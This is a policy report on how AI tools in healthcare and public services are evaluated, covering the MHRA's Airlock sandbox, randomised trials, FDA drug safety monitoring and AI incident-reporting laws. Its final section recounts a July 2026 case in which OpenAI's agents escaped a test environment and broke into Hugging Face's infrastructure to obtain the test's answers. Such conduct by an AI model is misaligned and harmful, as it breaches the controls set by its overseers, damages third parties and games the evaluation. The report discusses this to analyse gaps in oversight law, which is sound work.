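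All seven took part in simulation workshops, where regulators, clinicians, patients and developers talked through scenarios. Only three also tested their products on data: TORTUS; Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts discharge summaries; and Panakeia's PANProfiler, which reads slides of bowel tissue for signs of cancer. The MHRA calls this real-world testing, but it used retrospective or synthetic data, and the products played no part in decisions about care. This protected patients but also meant nobody could observe whether the products helped or harmed them.

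In the most striking result, TORTUS's guardrails cut the share of notes with output outside the product's intended purpose from about 39% to 20%. An AI note-taker might add a diagnosis that the doctor never made, which could change the product's legal classification. TORTUS ran the test on its own product, and the comparison with and without a safeguard resembles an experiment. The figures are still hard to assess because the programme report gives percentages without the number of notes behind them and leaves the detail to separate case studies. Output outside the intended purpose is also not necessarily harmful, since it may be true, and the doctor may delete it.

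A product can also come to resemble a medical device as its maker adds features. Numan makes an AI system that supports people trying to lose weight. Workshop participants were comfortable with it giving general advice on diet and exercise. But they thought it began to look like a medical device once it combined test results, a long memory of the user's health and personal advice within a clinical pathway. The MHRA therefore advises manufacturers to review features together as well as one at a time.

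A pilot can't show whether software is worse than doctors unless it measures the doctors too. Octopath's software for reading tissue slides found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If so, a study that counted every disagreement with a pathologist as an error would count some of the software's correct findings as mistakes. On note-taking, some of the MHRA's advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee that standard in their own transcription.

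MHRA hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate phase 2 independently. Woodnewton interviewed participants, observed some activities and ran a survey. It looked at how well MHRA had delivered the programme, what MHRA had learned from the earlier pilot phase, and whether the model could grow. Participants were very satisfied with the workshops, the communication and the chance to talk openly with a regulator. Some found the workshops too theoretical or dominated by people who knew the regulations well. Technical experts said that testing needed six to 12 months. Participants complained most consistently that the lessons had not become clear guidance for everyone else, and one said the real value would come when they were "translated into guidance and regulation."

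Woodnewton's brief was delivery, learning and growth, and satisfied participants are good evidence on those. But none of this measures safety. The evaluation leaves open whether the seven firms fixed faults they would otherwise have missed, whether the 44 rejected applicants did just as well alone, and whether patients will come to less harm. The complaint about guidance is also more serious than it sounds, because when a firm uses public money to resolve a regulatory question about its own product, only that firm benefits until others can read the answer.

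The Airlock's findings have since informed MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). In October the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Yet MHRA still warns on its *AI Airlock* page that the programme's reports "do not constitute formal guidance". The first aim of phase 3 is to turn them into guidance, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), which gives a budget of £1.2 million a year from the Department of Health and Social Care for 2026–2029.

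Phase 3 opened for applications on 6 October 2026 and focuses on monitoring after release, the area where least is known. The budget limits what MHRA can attempt. Even with a whole year's funding, a trial big enough to show whether a safeguard halves a harm that occurs once in 10,000 consultations would have about £1.30 to spend per consultation. For harms that rare, phase 3 will have to use records that hospitals and firms already keep.

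### What a randomised trial adds

A regulator and a firm use a sandbox to look for problems that nobody has listed yet, while researchers use a randomised trial to measure an effect they have defined in advance. J-PAL argues that AI systems produce plenty of data on usage and technical performance, but that these data alone can't show whether anyone is healthier or better off. It also concedes that completed trials are still scarce.

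Kelly and colleagues' guidance covers trials in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and measure how both groups perform. The 33 guidelines come under five principles. A funder can apply them to any proposal by asking whether the measure captures what matters, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result would hold elsewhere, whether the numbers are large enough, and whether outsiders can check the work. Kelly and colleagues warn in particular about people in the comparison group who quietly use their own chatbot, which makes the two groups more alike and hides the tool's effect. A trial therefore needs to monitor what both groups are using.

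Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a trial with Colorado's labour department, which decides who qualifies for unemployment benefit. Their tool drafts the follow-up questions that officials send to claimants and employers. Eight officials worked through 200 old claims. Each claim went to four officials, two with the tool and two without, and each official alternated weeks with and without it. This crossover design let researchers mainly compare each official's work with the tool to the same official's work without it. The officials differed so much that a trial comparing separate groups would have needed far more people than the department could spare. Six reviewers compared the resulting 788 drafts in pairs, without knowing where any draft came from.

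The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.8). A true saving of more than a minute looks unlikely, based on that p-value. The reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with the tool (p = 0.37). Those drafts contained slightly more questions, an average of 4.3 against 3.8 without the tool, which means a little more work for whoever answers them. Yet all eight officials called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly.

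An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would have bought this tool, and one that compared it only with past practice might have too. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But drafts from the comparison group, officials who wrote without AI during the trial, also beat the originals, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these officials may have been unusually skilled, free from the pressure of a backlog, or more careful because they knew they were in a study.

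With only eight people, the trial could miss a modest effect. Officials may also have picked up ideas from the tool and used them in the weeks without it, which would shrink the difference. Only two officials said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and both wrote clearly better drafts with it. This hints that the tool could help weaker staff, but two people are too few to confirm it. Because the claims were old, no claimant received a question, so the trial can't show whether the tool would lead to fewer wrongful refusals, the harm that matters most.

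Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a study of a chatbot for caseworkers who help people apply for public benefits. The study combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, but they tended to use it less over time. A trial based only on test questions would have missed that decline. Nava PBC, whose lab built the chatbot, evaluated it with researchers from Georgetown and Cornell Tech. When a developer helps evaluate its own tool, a funder should ask for the outside researchers to hold the data and have final say over the report's text.

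Which design to pay for depends on what the funder wants to know.

| What the funder wants to know | Suitable design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong, and which rules don't fit | Sandbox | Numan's features adding up to a medical device |
| How often a common fault occurs | Count in a small pilot | TORTUS's output outside its purpose |
| Whether a tool improves on current practice | Randomised trial | Time and quality of drafts in Colorado |
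| How often a rare harm occurs | Monitoring of wide use | A wrong dose once in 10,000 consultations |

Public bodies that want to run their own evaluations can use published guidance. The Evaluation Task Force's *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools* introduces an AI annex to the Magenta Book, the UK government's manual on evaluation. In the US, Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Daniel Ho published *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration* in November 2026. The brief, on Stanford HAI's *Government, Public Administration* page, covers AI tools in high-stakes public services.

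Money and staff are harder to find than advice. Colorado's trial drew partly on the time of officials and reviewers who had a backlog of claims to clear. RegLab, the Stanford group behind the trial, had support from Arnold Ventures and two Stanford bodies, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*. Every other US state also runs unemployment insurance and can read the results for free, so no state has much reason to go first. Ho and colleagues note that the US Treasury has fewer than five full-time evaluators among more than 100,000 staff. They want foundations to set up an AI evaluation fund, along with an independent body modelled on MDRC, a nonprofit that has tested American social programmes since the 1970s.

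### How pilots go wrong

Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that agreed to license a new AI platform from a startup. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, but the licence barred it from conducting any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed only after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suspect that the clause may have been boilerplate, or that the school had more bargaining power than it realised. A buyer can avoid such a clause with little effort by reading the licence early and having the clause struck while the vendor still wants the sale and the publicity. A funder can go further and pay nothing until the contract permits testing, outside evaluators and publication.

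American federal agencies already have part of this protection. White House guidance requires their AI contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation, and forbids terms that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" the vendor's test procedures or results. But internal disclosure is little help to a hospital or a state government, and a later administration can withdraw the guidance. Ho and colleagues therefore propose that Congress or the White House budget office declare no-testing clauses unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

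A pilot that relies on volunteers can overstate a tool's benefits, because sites that volunteer tend to have keen staff and decent computers. Suppose the hospitals that volunteer make up a fifth of the total, and a tool cuts errors by 30% there and by 5% elsewhere. If all hospitals start with the same number of errors, the national reduction is 10%, a third of what the pilot would show. Randomly choosing which volunteers get the tool makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical. The funder should instead invite a random sample from a list of all eligible sites and pay for staff time at those that hesitate. Some will still refuse, and the final report should describe how they differ from the sites that took part.

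Models also change so quickly that a pilot's results can become less relevant before they are published. Claimants' data had to stay on the department's own systems, so Magesh and colleagues built their tool on a small version of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. They published in March 2026. By then, an agency that could use the latest commercial models had good reason to doubt that the disappointing result applied to it, although an agency under the same privacy rules had less reason to doubt it.

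Kelly and colleagues recommend pinning the model, so that everyone in the trial uses the same version throughout. This keeps the comparison clean, but the results may apply to a version that is no longer sold. It is therefore sensible to keep a set of cases from the pilot and run each new version on them. NHS England's Safe Summarisation team worked out a similar system in the Airlock. A change to the model or its instructions can't go ahead until it passes set checks, which use the same measures as the routine monitoring. If a new version makes different kinds of errors, the funder can pay to repeat part of the pilot. Some live monitoring has to continue, because old cases can't show how users respond to the new version. The plan should also let the vendor fix a dangerous fault mid-trial, as long as the researchers record the date and analyse the periods before and after separately.

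The last failure is paying for studies that firms would have done anyway, which is the hardest to see because the pilot itself may go well. If a funder pays £200,000 for each of ten studies, and the firms would have done six of them without the money, the four extra studies cost the public £500,000 each. Phase 3 of the Airlock runs this risk, since British law already requires manufacturers to monitor their medical devices after release. Public support is most likely to add something when it goes to work that the law doesn't require and firms have little reason to do, such as a comparison group, measures that several manufacturers share, or publication in a form that competitors can use.

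Funders can ask applicants to submit their existing test plans and legal duties before they learn what the grant covers, and then pay only for work beyond those, though firms may still understate their plans. If there are more suitable applicants than places, as there may well have been among the Airlock's 51 applicants, the funder can choose between them by lottery and follow up both the selected and the rejected firms. If the rejected firms run the same tests and publish just as much, the grant is changing very little. Seven places are too few to establish this in one round, but a funder that keeps the same measures can combine results from several rounds.

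## What drug safety monitoring shows about required reporting

Medicines regulators have spent decades looking for harms that are too rare to find before a medicine is widely used. If a medicine causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss it, yet the medicine will harm 100 of the first million people who take it. Trials are also usually short and usually leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, many of whom take the medicine once it is on sale. Regulators therefore approve medicines on incomplete evidence and keep monitoring them afterwards.

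Regulators have three ways to monitor drug safety. They can collect reports of suspected harm from doctors, pharmacists, patients and manufacturers (spontaneous reporting), search existing health records without waiting for a report (active surveillance), or require a manufacturer to carry out a further study. Under American law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, can require a safety study only if it first concludes that neither the reports nor Sentinel, its system for searching records, would answer the question. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes this rule.

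| Layer | Who does the work | Who pays in the US | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | Doctors, patients and manufacturers report; FDA staff review | Those who report bear their own costs; user fees and taxes pay for the review | Noticing harms nobody expected |
| Required studies | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Questions that existing data can't answer |
| Active surveillance | The FDA, its contractors and the holders of health records | User fees and taxes | Measuring rates and testing suspicions |

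### How much spontaneous reporting misses

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that estimated what share of reactions to medicines goes unreported. The median estimate was 94%, as Chen, Faviez and colleagues (2018) note in *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

The width of that range matters as much as the median. Suppose a regulator receives 60 reports of a reaction. If 94% of cases go unreported, there were 1,000 cases. If 82% do, there were about 330, and if 98% do, there were 3,000. The regulator can't multiply the reports by a standard factor, because it doesn't know which factor applies to this medicine and reaction.

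Serious reactions are reported little more often, with a median of 95% unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Over six years the country had 674 cases, and its monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. Yet staff at one Australian centre had reported the cases of 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so low reporting isn't inevitable.

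Clinicians' reasons for not reporting drug reactions are mostly mundane. In a review of 50 studies that Aung and colleagues cite, the attitude most often linked to under-reporting was ignorance of the requirements (95%). Fear of litigation or investigation was linked to it much less often (24%). In another study, doctors said they had not reported reactions that were already well known (76%), too trivial (71%) or of uncertain cause (66%). On this evidence, a hospital would get more reports by explaining what to report and shortening the form than by promising legal protection. The ranking may differ for manufacturers, which have far more to lose from a lawsuit than doctors do.

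Many of the reports that do arrive lack the details an investigator needs. Researchers found only 4.4% of 999 Brazilian reports complete enough to assess what had caused the reaction, and rated 12.7% of 613 reports from French general practitioners as well documented. A Japanese study of more than 8,000 reports rated 76% as well documented, but it used a different standard. Even so, 15% of the Japanese reports lacked the information needed to work out how long after starting the medicine the patient fell ill.

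Patients' accounts can fill some of the gap. Chen and colleagues used software to search 21 million posts from five French health forums for reactions to methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It found 3,443 posts about the medicine and 61 suspected reactions. Two experts checked its accuracy, and it scored 0.57, where 1 would mean no false finds and no missed ones. Software like this can help find posts worth checking, but a person still has to read them.

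### What a few reports can still reveal

Sparse reports are still useful because analysts can compare medicines with one another. This method is called disproportionality analysis. One common version, which Chen and colleagues used, is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares a reaction's share of the reports about one medicine with its share of the reports about all the others.

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports |
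|---|---|---|
| New medicine | 30 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 3% of reports about the new medicine and 0.5% of reports about other medicines, a ratio of 6. Analysts often take a closer look when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases.

Under-reporting largely cancels out in this calculation. If doctors had reported only half as many reactions of every kind, the new medicine would have 15 reports of liver failure out of 500, which is still 3%. The ratio is also unaffected if doctors report all reactions to new medicines more readily than reactions to old ones. It becomes misleading when they report one reaction to one medicine unusually often or rarely. If a newspaper story doubled the reports of liver failure with the new medicine, the ratio would rise to nearly 12 although no more patients had fallen ill. If a campaign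 about nausea brought in 2,000 extra reports for the new medicine, liver failure would fall to 1% of its total and the ratio to 2, which could hide a real problem.

The ratio doesn't measure risk. Another medicine could cause just as much liver failure but few other complaints. With 30 cases among only 300 reports, its ratio would be 20. The 30 reports can't be turned into a rate either, because the database doesn't record how many people took the medicine. The reported cases would come to 3 in 1,000 if 10,000 people took it, but 3 in a million if 10 million did. The number of unreported cases is also unknown.

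A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. FDA staff assess the reports and may consult larger databases, including Sentinel. They can then change the medicine's label, restrict its use or, rarely, remove it from the market, according to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*.

Sometimes one good report is enough to start this process. FDA staff came across a doctor's published report of an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a heart medicine of the type called beta-blockers. No database search had turned up the problem. The staff used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low, and they also checked spontaneous reports and poison centre records. The FDA then approved a warning on the labels of all beta-blockers.

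### Why required studies run late

When reports and records are not enough, the regulator can require the manufacturer to produce new evidence. This evidence often arrives late. One comparison of cancer drugs found that 61% of the obligations European regulators had imposed were delayed, compared with 40% of those American regulators had imposed.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the two regulators because they are percentages of obligations, not medicines, and each regulator sets its own obligations. Suppose one regulator asks for ten studies and four run late, while another asks for five and three run late. The second has the worse percentage, 60% against 40%, but fewer late studies. A delayed study may still arrive, so neither regulator's figure is the share of studies that never appear.

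Some delay is unavoidable because a study of side effects needs people who take the medicine. The FDA has the same trouble with studies it runs itself. Between 2022 and 2024 it was using Sentinel to follow 12 medicines for which it had planned monitoring at the time of approval. For seven of them, it was still checking whether enough people took the medicine to make a study possible. It approved ustekinumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, in September 2016, and more than six years passed before it had finished assessing the risk of serious infection. (It found no need to act.)

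Manufacturers also have less reason to hurry once a product is on sale. Before approval, delays in producing evidence delay revenue, but afterwards the revenue comes in whether or not the study gets done. Suppose the study costs £20 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a harm that would cut the firm's profits by £300 million. Doing the study would then cost the firm £50 million on average, unless a clean result would help sales, so a £5 million fine for lateness would be too small to persuade the firm to do it.

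The regulator could threaten to withdraw the medicine, but that would hurt patients who are doing well on it. The regulator would also have to defend the withdrawal without the evidence the missing study should have supplied. Meanwhile, recruiting for the study gets harder, since few patients will agree to be randomly assigned the new medicine or an older one when their doctor can simply prescribe the new one. A regulator has much more leverage if it sets the study's design and deadline before approval, and makes the approval expire unless the results arrive.

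### How Sentinel searches health records

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build an active surveillance system, Sentinel, which went into full operation in 2016. The records stay with the insurers and health care organisations that hold them, which the FDA calls data partners. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes the procedure. Each partner converts its records into a common format. The Sentinel Operations Center, which runs the system under contract, writes one program and sends it to the partners, which run it on their own records and return results that don't identify patients. The centre then adds up the results. The FDA designs the studies and interprets the totals but has no direct access to the records.

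Suppose the FDA wants to know how often a medicine leads to serious infections. One insurer might return 12 infections among 4,000 new users, and another 20 among 6,000. Together that is a rate of 32 per 10,000, which the FDA can compare with the rate among similar patients on a different medicine. Spontaneous reports can't provide a rate because they include only people who came to harm.

By April 2024 the database contained more than 371 million patient identifiers. That exceeds the US population, presumably because people who change insurers appear more than once. About 129 million people were enrolled and generating new data at the time. Most of the records are insurance claims, which list the medicines pharmacists dispensed and the diagnoses doctors billed for.

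Sentinel has completed 784 analyses since 2016, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a December 2025 meeting with industry. These analyses contributed to 12 label changes, four safety announcements, eight application reviews and one product withdrawal, among other things. The most common result is a finding that the FDA doesn't need to act, as in 17 of the 86 studies it advanced from 2022 to 2024.

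Reassuring evidence can be valuable because it can help regulators remove unnecessary requirements. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other treatments haven't helped, but it can destroy white blood cells. From 2015, a safety programme required patients taking it to have regular blood tests. The FDA used Sentinel to see how many patients were having the tests and how often the harm occurred. After seeing this and other evidence, its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's paperwork was unnecessary for safe use, and the FDA ended the programme in 2025.

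These counts come from the FDA and its contractor. They record decisions to which Sentinel contributed, but don't show whether those decisions would have been different without it. The counts can also make the work look broader than it was. For example, the FDA has completed assessments of 16 serious risks that it assigned to Sentinel in place of a manufacturer's study, but those risks concern only four products, and eight of them concern one alcohol injection.

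The FDA has not yet found a confirmed new harm through Sentinel alone. Since 2022 it has used Sentinel to scan for unexpected problems without a particular suspicion in mind, covering eight products by December 2025. Two scans produced alerts that merited a formal look, and the FDA closed both at the preliminary stage. So far, people have raised the suspicions and the FDA has used Sentinel to test them, which is a good reason to keep spontaneous reporting once a record-searching system exists.

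Sentinel's biggest limitation is its records. Between 2016 and 2021 the FDA raised 330 safety concerns and judged that Sentinel's core system couldn't address 197 of them, about 60%. A Sentinel System (2024) presentation gives the lack of detailed clinical data as a key reason. An insurance claim might show that a patient had a liver test but not the result. The FDA has since linked claims to electronic health records for more than 25 million people. In the next version, Sentinel 3.0, the FDA plans to put all the data on one central platform that its own staff can search.

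Outside evidence on the 2007 law is less favorable. Besides ordering active surveillance, the law gave the FDA more power to require studies and label changes. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* examined nearly two decades of drug approvals and found no statistically significant change in the overall time to a medicine's first safety action, AJMC reports. This result is hard to interpret because better monitoring should bring some actions forward but also prevent some unnecessary ones. The time to first action also doesn't measure how many patients were harmed or whether the action was right.

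### What Sentinel costs

The clearest public figures are contract ceilings. In 2019 the FDA awarded a contract worth up to $220 million over five years, or $44 million a year, according to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2019). The FDA raised that ceiling during the pandemic. A bridge contract from March 2026 allows up to $31.7 million over 18 months, according to HigherGov (2026), which compiles data on federal awards.

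At $44 million a year, Sentinel would cost 34 cents for each person contributing new data. Over three years, that would average about $1.5 million for each of the 86 studies from 2022–2024. An extra study should cost far less, because most of the money goes to keeping the system ready. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA spent $10 million of user fees on Sentinel's core functions, of which only $2.4 million went to analysing safety questions. The rest went to data, tools, staff training, development and communication.

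A funder who pays for one study at a time will never build a system like this. The first study's budget would have to cover converting everyone's records to a common format, which costs more than the answer to any single question is worth.

### Who pays the regulator, and what they ask in return

Since 1992, drug companies have paid user fees to the FDA. They pay when they apply for approval and then annually for each approved product. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion that the agency spent that financial year on its programme for reviewing medicines, which includes safety monitoring after approval, and taxes covered the rest.

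Sentinel's $10 million comes to about $3,600 for each of the 2,781 products whose manufacturers paid the annual fee. A compulsory fee prevents free riding, and few manufacturers would notice an amount this small.

The arrangement comes up for renewal every five years. The FDA negotiates with industry over what it will do with the money, and Congress then has to pass a new law. In the latest round, a group on safety monitoring began meeting in late 2025. It included five FDA officials and representatives of two trade associations, some of whom worked for Johnson & Johnson and Amgen. On 20 November, FDA officials confirmed they wanted money only to maintain Sentinel, not to improve it. On 4 December, they proposed keeping its annual operating funds at the existing level. They didn't ask to renew $16.25 million for projects on pregnancy and statistical methods, which were due to finish.

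The dispute peaked on 10 December, when industry asked how much Sentinel had cost each year since 2018 and how much of that had come from fees and from taxes. Its negotiators said that fees were meant to supplement public money, not replace it. FDA officials replied that the figures were historical and that the forthcoming tender for Sentinel 3.0 would be a better guide to future costs. Within a week, the FDA had shared a breakdown of staff by position and the public ceiling on the contract, but the two sides still disagreed about funding.

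The law supports industry's argument, but the protection it gives is weak. The FDA may spend fees only if it also spends at least as much tax money on reviewing medicines as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That floor was $288 million in 2025, and the FDA spent $399 million of tax money, so Congress could have cut $111 million without breaching it. Fees can't replace the 1997 level of public funding, but they can pay for everything the programme has added since. Between 2021 and 2025 the programme's spending grew by $260 million, and fees supplied $250 million of that. Without the split industry requested, it is impossible to tell whether the same has happened to Sentinel.

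The companies also had an interest in the outcome, because when the FDA decides it can answer a question with Sentinel, the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for its own study. Industry negotiators said they expected Sentinel to replace more of these studies as it matured. They also asked the FDA to explain these decisions more fully, give companies wider access to the data and hold quarterly meetings. In January 2026 they raised a related complaint about safety studies, and the FDA discussed reviewing companies' outlines for such studies before a medicine's approval. According to the FDA, the two sides agreed on 28 January on wording about these outlines and, in principle, on resources.

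The proposed agreement, which the FDA published in August 2026, continues support for Sentinel 3.0. Many of its new commitments concern the speed and predictability of reviews, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The FDA must send Congress a final version by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, and the current law expires on 30 September.

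There is fairly good evidence that fees give industry more influence over the regulator's priorities. The FDA would lose more than three-quarters of this programme's budget if the law lapsed, so it has a strong reason to reach a deal. Companies help to write the commitments, including those on safety monitoring. The law also bars the FDA from spending fees on some activities, such as reviewing advertising once a medicine is on sale and most compliance work after approval. Patients and doctors can comment on the agreement, but they did not take part in the negotiating meetings.

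There is much less evidence here that paying fees lets a company influence findings about its own product. The FDA pools the fees, so no company pays for the findings on its own product. During the talks with industry, the FDA refused to give details of individual projects and said parts of industry's proposal were unworkable. Fees can still have a less visible influence, though. The FDA asked only to maintain a system that had been unable to address most of the safety concerns put to it, and the minutes don't show whether it would have asked for more if someone else had been paying.

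The FDA argues that fees give it more staff than taxes alone would, so safe and effective medicines reach patients sooner. Its negotiators also said the agency and industry share responsibility for drug safety after approval. Fees are steadier than annual budgets, too. The FDA carried $414 million in fees into the following year, and most of it could keep reviewers working if Congress failed to pass a budget on time.

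The companies' side largely agrees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that a review took more than 29 months on average in 1992, and that the median time to approval for standard applications is now 12 months. The Chamber credits the fees for this. The fees probably did help a lot, since they paid for reviewers, but comparing two dates can't separate their effect from other changes over 30 years. Companies also value speed more than monitoring, so a regulator that depends on them may find it easier to raise money for quick approvals than for finding out later which approvals were mistakes.

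### What carries over to AI

Using reports to find problems and records to measure how often they occur should also work well for AI. A clinician who notices that an AI note-taker has invented an allergy can report a problem that no one had thought to test for, and a search of many hospitals' records can then show how often it happens. Sentinel's method of sending queries to wherever the data is held also suits hospitals and developers that won't hand over their records, as long as they first agree on a common format. The lesson about leverage applies even more directly, because an AI developer has the same reasons as a drug company to neglect a promised study after release.

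AI products often lack three things that drug monitoring relies on. The first is stability. Ustekinumab was the same substance in 2016 and in 2023, so the FDA could add up years of records. Suppose clinicians use an AI note-taker in 10,000 consultations a month, and its maker changes the model every month. If a harm occurs on average once in 10,000 consultations, each version has only a 63% chance of causing at least one case before the next replaces it. Analysts can combine records from different versions only if they have reason to think all of them share the fault.

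Medicines also have an identifiable prescriber. A prescription records who took what and when, and the doctor who wrote it may connect a new symptom with a new medicine. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home has no prescriber to make that connection. Hospitals have clinicians, but they are poorly placed to report harm that arises because they have stopped checking the notes.

Finally, Sentinel works because medicines and diagnoses have standard codes. An insurance claim doesn't show whether AI drafted the consultation note, which version did so or whether the doctor corrected it. Records outside medicine reveal even less about AI's role. If an AI tool leads an official to wrongly refuse somebody unemployment benefit, the file may contain only an ordinary refusal. Analysts also need agreed categories of harm to count reports consistently and calculate a reporting ratio.

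AI developers have one advantage over drug companies. A developer that hosts its product can log every use, while a drug company doesn't know exactly who took its tablets. But the developer then holds the count of uses, and the hospital holds the evidence of what happened to the patients. For drugs, an insurance claim puts both in one place. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents will not connect the two by themselves. A hospital could start by having its software record the product's name and version in every note that AI has drafted, which would cost little and would let researchers later compare those patients with others.

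## How to require reports after deployment

An incident-reporting law requires a firm that learns of a serious failure in its AI system to tell a public authority within a set time. The law covers only disclosure, so it does little good unless firms look for their failures and someone turns the reports into findings others can use. By December 2026, the EU and California had such laws in force for developers of the largest models, and New York's was about to take effect.

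### What the laws require in December 2026

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same threshold as California |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Same definition as California |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
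| How fast | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Status | The AI Office can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the voluntary code, which gives signatories two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

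The American definition is narrower. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York and California both require a report when:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage;
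- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer outside a test of deception, and gets round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's lawmakers considered a broader duty to report hacking but narrowed it to cases of physical harm, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Illinois has passed a similar law, with a 72-hour deadline, that also takes effect at the start of 2027.

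None of the American definitions covers the everyday harm that most deployers worry about. If an AI note-taker invents an allergy and a patient dies because they didn't get the right drug, neither California nor New York requires a report unless the developer lost control of the model. In the EU, a death can count as a serious incident, but the developer of the underlying model may never hear about it.

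The US has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists other rules that can apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. A firm that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and nobody hurt, may have no duty to tell anyone. A bill to change this reached the House of Representatives in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). As of 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly required firms to report AI agents that break out of their controls.

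In October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the firm, but not actions an agent takes because an attacker planted instructions.

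The White House has gone further in its statements, but much of the detail is still missing. Its AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put a defence official in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A November bulletin from NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. ("SI" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that California also has choices to make, including how to sort the reports it receives.

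### How the rules handled the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, essentially to steal the test's answers, according to Mission Local.

At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under the definition, OpenAI's loss of control of its agents did not qualify because nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception comes closest, but it would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York uses the same criteria, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference.

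OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the attack, since it caused no death, injury, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. A developer that has signed the code of practice has promised more than the Act clearly requires, and OpenAI's report rested largely on that promise.

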